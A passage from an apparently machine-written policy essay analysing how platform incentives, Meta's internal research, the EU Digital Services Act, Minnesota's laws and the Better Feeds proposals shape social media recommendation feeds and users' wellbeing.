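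The charge of lying to the Senate is harder to assess from the pilot alone, because the question was about teenage girls and correlation. The plaintiffs also rely on other research, including a 2019 study in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety. When the districts filed their brief, the underlying documents weren't public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge has since refused to rule for the companies without a trial in the first of the districts' cases. The ruling means there is something for a jury to decide, but it doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

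Evidence other than Mercury also suggests that legal risk affects research at Meta. MLex, a news service on regulation, reports that in September 2021, after the leak, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop studying harm to its users' mental health. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reports that he wrote in an email that Apple doesn't seem to study such things. He may well be right, and a company that doesn't look for harm avoids the headlines that leaked findings bring.

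Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told US senators that lawyers reviewed his work at every stage. He claims they often said that a study couldn't go ahead because having the data would be "risky" for Meta, or that he must first change it to collect less incriminating answers. Meta's critics at After Babel report that in October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found probable cause (a much lower standard than proof) to lift the confidentiality of advice that Meta's lawyers had given its researchers. She did so under an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

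Meta kept asking, though. In 2023 it began to follow 4,000 American teenagers over a school year, and it surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries about how well they could control their use of its apps. The districts' brief says the school-year study went ahead only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute. Someone working on that study objected to a catchy acronym because it would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

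The Los Angeles jury blamed the companies for not warning people about risks they knew of, rather than for knowing about them. A company that asks about harm, finds some and fixes it may therefore be legally safer than one that never asks, particularly if a court decides that the second company should have known anyway. But the person who proposes a survey can't promise that anyone will act on the results. For them, the worst outcome is getting a clear answer that the company does nothing about, and they can avoid that by not asking.

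Legal fear presumably affects some questions much more than others. Lawyers are unlikely to object to "Was this video worth your time?" Questions about lost sleep, bullying and self-control are riskier, but the answers are also the most informative about wellbeing. This may be one reason companies publish many more papers on predicting satisfaction with a video than on whether people's lives are going better.

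### When users' interests and profits coincide

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants its users to be happy, but their formulas also work for a platform with other aims. In the earlier example, the user wants five items per session, gains 1 from each of them and loses 1 from each further item. The table shows what happens if the platform can make its feed as moreish as it likes and chooses the most moreish feed that is still profitable.

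| Situation | Items she sees | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| She pays a subscription | 5 | 5, before the fee |
| Advertising, and she can leave freely | 10 | 0 |
| Advertising, and her time is worth 1.3 elsewhere | 7.7 | 0 |
| Advertising, and staying away would cost her 2 | 12 | −2 |
| Advertising, and she notices only half the cost of her time | 20 | −10 |

A platform that sells subscriptions wants users to value the feed as much as possible, because that value limits what it can charge. The experiment on ideal preferences gives this some support, since people said they would pay more for recommendations fitted to those preferences, though the question was hypothetical. In practice, subscriptions don't fully align the platform's interests with the user's. A customer who forgets to cancel pays as much as one who loves the service, and in 2014 Netflix, which relied on subscriptions, still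 used whether people watched as its key metric.

A platform paid per item makes the feed more moreish until the user is about to quit, so the ease of leaving limits how moreish the feed gets. If a rival or a hobby makes her time worth 1.3 per item, the platform has to let her stop after about eight items a session to keep her at all. This limit only works if the platform looks far enough ahead. With an even more moreish feed, she would see 14 items a session until she realised she was wasting her time. A company that counted only this month's income would choose that feed, and one that counted the next five years probably would not.

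Lock-in removes the limit, because if staying away means missing her friends' messages, she will put up with a feed that is worse than nothing, just as the pupils do. Habit has much the same effect, since people who open an app automatically never compare it with anything else. According to the school districts, early results from Meta's study of American teenagers showed that 28 per cent had trouble controlling their Instagram use and 37 per cent used it with little attention, which the researchers took as a sign of possibly unintended or habitual use. Coming back every day is weak evidence that Instagram is worth it to those teenagers.

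The case in the last row of the table is the hardest for a company to detect from its own figures. The user sleeps badly because she scrolls at night, but she blames her job, so she never thinks of leaving. A two-year test of retention would show nothing wrong, and if asked, she would say the app wasn't bad for her. The company could still find out by giving a random group of users a less habit-forming feed and asking them and a control group how they sleep. But it has no financial reason to look for this harm, and its lawyers might prefer not to have the result in writing.

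## What could change platforms' incentives?

A company that sells attention has reasons to ignore users' answers, however good its surveys are. Governments can require it to respect users' choices, publish what it learns or pay for the harm it does. They can also make it easier for people to have someone else rank what they see. European law has gone furthest on choice, while American states have relied more on disclosure and lawsuits.

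### A feed without profiling

Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are meant to stop platforms from offering users a choice and then undermining it. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. It also requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred option directly and easily, as CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains. Article 38 requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one option without profiling. Article 25 bans dark patterns.

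Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, but according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, Meta had hidden it behind a logo, and the apps returned to the profiled feed every time people opened them. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to Ireland's regulator in April 2025 and later sued Meta.

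On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that choosing the other feed takes a deliberate action, so a user who merely moves to another part of the app can't plausibly have meant to undo that choice. The court gave Meta two weeks to preserve users' choice and make the option easy to reach, or pay a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

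Meta replied that the work would take at least six to twelve months. A higher court suspended the order until the end of the year, and by 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling, Meta had made the changes for about 96 per cent of Dutch users.

Meta appealed, but dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA; it plans to contest that finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Once a company reaches the maximum, further delay costs it nothing. At €100,000 a day, that would have taken 50 days under the old limit and takes 100 under the new one. By May, Meta had gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that a win there might let it restore the old design.

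The ruling applies only in the Netherlands, and it doesn't prohibit controls that few people notice. The appeal judges accepted that a small downward arrow beside "For You" was clear enough, because people recognize it as a menu symbol. According to EDRi, people who switched feeds also lost direct access to features such as messages. The judges didn't decide whether that was lawful, because Bits of Freedom hadn't made a claim about it.

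The feed without profiling that Article 38 requires does not follow users' stated preferences either. In EU law, profiling includes using personal data to predict what someone likes, so this feed cannot use a model that predicts which posts a particular user would call worth her time. It usually shows posts in date order instead. If a platform built a feed around users' own requests, Article 27 would oblige it to make that feed easy to select, but none of the three articles obliges it to build one.

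Nobody seems to know yet whether the Dutch remedy has helped users. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they have gained. In August 2025, the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to measure how often people switch feeds or give explicit feedback. The Dutch case would be a good place to start, because users in Belgium didn't get the lasting choice and could serve as a comparison group. The last 4 per cent of Dutch users were due to keep the old design until mid-March, so they would make an even better comparison group if Meta picked them at random. Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers access to platforms' data, as the law firm Freshfields explains, so an outside team could ask for these figures.

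### What Minnesota requires

Outsiders usually can't tell how much a ranking depends on what users say. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, is meant to change that. The enacted law requires only disclosure, although Tech and Social Cohesion describes it as requiring controls for users' preferences and limiting algorithms that ignore them. The proposal would have given users input on the algorithm, according to FOX 9's *Social media restrictions in Minnesota focus of new bills*.

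Minnesota's statute *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to explain how they assess users' expressed preferences and weight them against other signals. Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effect on how much people viewed or engaged with content that went against their preferences. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

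Under Minnesota Statutes' *Definitions*, expressed preferences must be "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous", and a platform can't infer them from time spent, comments or reshares. This would stop a company from presenting engagement data as evidence of what users had asked for.

Publishing a weight may reveal little, however, because its effect depends on how much the predictions vary, and some systems use survey answers only in training. Platforms could inform people better by reporting how many of the first 50 posts in a typical feed would change if they ignored users' answers. If the figure were 3 on one platform and 20 on another, people could see which company gave the answers more influence without understanding the formulas.

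A platform that never asks its users anything could presumably comply with the law by saying so. The law therefore does more to expose companies that ignore their users' answers than to make companies ask for them.

A lawsuit has limited the law's effect so far. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, sued on 30 June 2025, the day before the law took effect. MediaPost reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce it against NetChoice's members until the court had ruled on their request to block it. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The legislature has since added another disclosure requirement: from July 2027, platforms must disclose how they estimate users' ages.

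Minnesota has gone further for children under 16. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* bans infinite scrolling, autoplay and feeds selected using personal information on these children's accounts, with an exception for requests that a child makes during the current session. The governor signed the law in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and it takes effect next year.

A 14-year-old could therefore ask for videos about restoring clocks and get them, but the app apparently couldn't use her request the next day. She would have to ask again or follow accounts that post such videos. The Dutch court held that making people repeat a choice in every session infringes their autonomy. Minnesota's law would make children repeat their choices, because it doesn't distinguish between remembering what they asked for and remembering what they clicked on.

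### Checking the Better Feeds proposals

Lawmakers don't have to choose between today's default feeds and chronological ones. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls that a "false choice" and proposes rules for ranking by what users value in the long run. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) turns the idea into a draft for legislatures. Members have introduced versions in Minnesota and Illinois, and parts of it in Alabama, but none appears to have become law. Together, the proposals would make platforms

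- give users an accessible way to state their preferences
- take "all reasonable steps" to make recommendations consistent with those preferences
- provide default recommendations optimised for long-term user value instead of engagement
- continuously run holdout experiments of 12 months or more and publish the aggregate results.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) requires predictions of long-term value to be supported by evidence of desires that users, or a representative group of them, have explicitly expressed. A platform couldn't satisfy the duty just by showing that people keep coming back.

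A regulator could check the interface by asking 500 ordinary users to tell the app that they want less football, and seeing how many manage it within a minute. If only 150 do, the interface is poor, however few clicks it takes. Counting clicks would be a weaker test. The model bill's standard is "minimal user interactions", and Minnesota's existing law defines an accessible interface as one that takes two clicks or fewer, but a menu two clicks away is no use to people who don't know it exists.

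To check that the feed follows requests, a regulator needs pairs of test accounts. Both accounts in a pair watch the same videos, and then one asks for less football. Suppose football stays at 20 per cent of recommendations for the accounts that didn't ask and falls to 18 per cent for those that did. The regulator would need at least 6,000 recommendations from each group to detect this difference reliably, and would then have to decide whether removing a tenth of the football was a reasonable step.

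The regulator should set that standard before the test. The two audits of YouTube's "not interested" button used different procedures and got very different results, and a company would prefer the procedure that made its button look more effective. A usable rule might require one clear request to at least halve a subject's share of the feed for a month, even if the user occasionally watches a video about it.

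The duty to optimise for long-term value is the hardest to check, because engineers can call any term in the formula "long-term value", whatever it predicts. A regulator could look at launch decisions instead. If time spent and users' answers supported opposite decisions in 40 tests, and the company followed time spent in 36 of them, that would be good evidence that it was optimising for time spent.

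Public holdouts would make it harder for companies to rely on two-week tests. An auditor would have to confirm that the company assigned people at random, named its outcomes in advance and surveyed those who had left. The Minnesota version of the bill includes an independent audit, according to the bill-tracking site track.mn. Large platforms in the EU already undergo an independent audit every year.

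Even an honest holdout only compares the current ranking with an older one, so a platform with a bad feed would pass as long as the feed did not get worse. Smaller platforms would also miss most changes in wellbeing. With 5,000 answers from the holdout and many more from other users, a platform could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.04 standard deviations, so it would do better to ask about specific experiences, such as unwanted messages.

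### Raising the cost of harm

Liability can cancel out what a platform earns from an extra minute of scrolling, while disclosure doesn't directly change those earnings. Suppose a feature brings in an extra $2 a year from each of 10 million teenagers, or $20 million in total. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in March 2026. At that amount per claim, four successful claims a year, or one for every 2.5 million teenagers, would make the feature unprofitable.

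Companies can't yet be sure that such verdicts will stand. Meta has appealed against that one, and a much larger trial began only in August. States are also bringing their own cases. *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the state's claims over TikTok's addictive design can go ahead.

Lawsuits are best suited to serious harm that somebody can prove. Someone who loses half an hour each night to videos they don't value has little to sue over. Platforms might turn off autoplay for teenagers because of liability, but they probably won't rank adults' feeds by considered preference for that reason.

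European regulators can act without waiting for an injured user to sue. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. In July 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had not adequately assessed how its addictive design affects users' physical and mental wellbeing. According to Fabbri, the Commission objected to features such as highly personalised recommendations, which it said can shift the brain into "autopilot mode".

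If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €6 billion, or 600 times the maximum penalty in the Dutch case. The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law meant to deal with manipulative and addictive design more widely.

These findings concern risk, so Meta could respond with breaks or time limits without changing the ranking. That might help people who scroll on impulse, but it wouldn't give them a feed closer to what they say they want.

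### Letting someone else rank the posts

If people could keep their friends on a platform but use another company's ranking, the platform would have to compete on the quality of its feed.

In the earlier example based on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user wants only five items a session but puts up with 12 because she would miss her friends if she stayed away. If she could switch to an outside feed that gave her a utility of 3, the platform could show her at most seven items before she preferred the other feed.

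Bluesky already lets people switch feeds in this way. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment there in which more diverse feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers caution that Bluesky's users lean left and that the effects on individual behaviour were modest. The experiment shows that an outside feed can be better in some respects, but not that competition would make a large platform improve its own feed.

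Bluesky designed its network to allow outside feeds. Facebook would have little reason to allow them, but a law could require it to. A bill before the Minnesota Legislature defines an "open protocol" through which social media platforms could exchange data, which is one thing outside feeds would need.

Somebody would still have to pay for the outside feeds. A provider that sold advertising would have the same reason as the platform to hold people's attention, while one that charged a fee would probably attract few users. Either kind of provider would also need access to posts by users' friends, who may not want another company to have them. Since most people keep the default, a platform that lost the attention of 3 per cent of its users to outside feeds might not improve its own feed for the other 97 per cent.

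### Free speech and American law

American rules about ranking must comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described organising and prioritising users' posts as editorial judgment. A federal judge in Arkansas cited that passage in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), which blocked a state law against features that companies know can cause harm. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that another judge blocked a Colorado requirement to tell minors about the health effects of social media.

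NetChoice's case against Minnesota's disclosure law relies on the same principle. It argues that the state can't make a platform reveal how it ranks posts any more than it could make a newspaper reveal how it edits stories. It also says the algorithms are trade secrets, and its lawyer Paul Taske told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*'Speech-police regime'*, 2025) that publishing them could help bad actors.

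The concern about bad actors is reasonable, since spammers would also want to know the weights. But X has voluntarily published its feed's code, so a large platform can evidently tolerate disclosure. A state could also require less revealing figures, such as the share of posts that users' answers affected. Neither point settles whether a state may compel the disclosure.

Courts have sometimes ruled against the platforms. A federal appeals court refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds, according to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, published by EPIC, a privacy group that supports such rules. The court noted that *Moody* had left open which algorithmic feeds count as expression, and that some justices had doubts about feeds driven by users' behaviour. In August 2026, a federal judge also denied requests by Meta and TikTok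 for injunctions against California's attorney general (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

Given these doubts, the more a company insists that its feed simply gives people what they tend to click on, the harder it is to present the feed as the company's own speech.

The Better Feeds proposals probably differ in how well they would stand up in court. A duty to carry out a user's request looks easier to defend than a duty to optimise for long-term value, because the user decides what the feed should favour. Under the second duty, a state agency would have to judge whether the company had chosen the right goal. Requiring platforms to disclose holdout results would raise the same questions about compelled speech as Minnesota's disclosures.

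### Who should ask the questions?

If a law made platforms report how satisfied their users were, companies could raise the figure without improving the feed. Suppose half of all sessions include many posts from friends, and people would call their time well spent after 75 per cent of those sessions and 45 per cent of the others. The true average is 60 per cent, but a company that asked only after sessions with many friends' posts could report 75 per cent. It could also choose a question that produces higher scores, or wait for its least satisfied users to leave.

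An outside body should therefore choose the wording, the timing and the people to ask. It should also change some questions each year, so a company can't train its ranking on all of them.

Companies may respond to liability by asking users fewer questions. If a law punishes companies only for what they know, a company can protect itself by not asking. Minnesota's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) compares platforms to tobacco companies on the grounds that platforms know their products can be hazardous.

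Lawmakers could create a safe harbour that stops plaintiffs from using a study against the company that ran it. If it had no conditions, a company could find a harm, do nothing and keep the evidence out of court. The law could instead protect only companies that register a study in advance, publish the results within six months and report what they did about them. Under those conditions, Meta would have lost protection for Project Mercury, its abandoned study of people who stopped using Facebook, because it didn't publish the pilot.

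Requiring every large platform to ask its users the same questions may work better. No platform could then protect itself by not asking, and juries could compare platforms on equal terms.

Governments could also pay for independent surveys, which require nothing from the platforms and so avoid most of the free-speech problem. The Neely Center already runs one on a small scale. If 30 per cent of a platform's users report a bad experience, measuring a change in that share to within one percentage point would take about 16,000 responses per survey. At $5 a response, each survey would cost $80,000 per platform, plus the cost of recruiting respondents.

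The platform would still have to randomly assign people to different rankings to find out whether the ranking caused a change. An independent body could then survey both groups and publish the answers, whether or not the company liked them.
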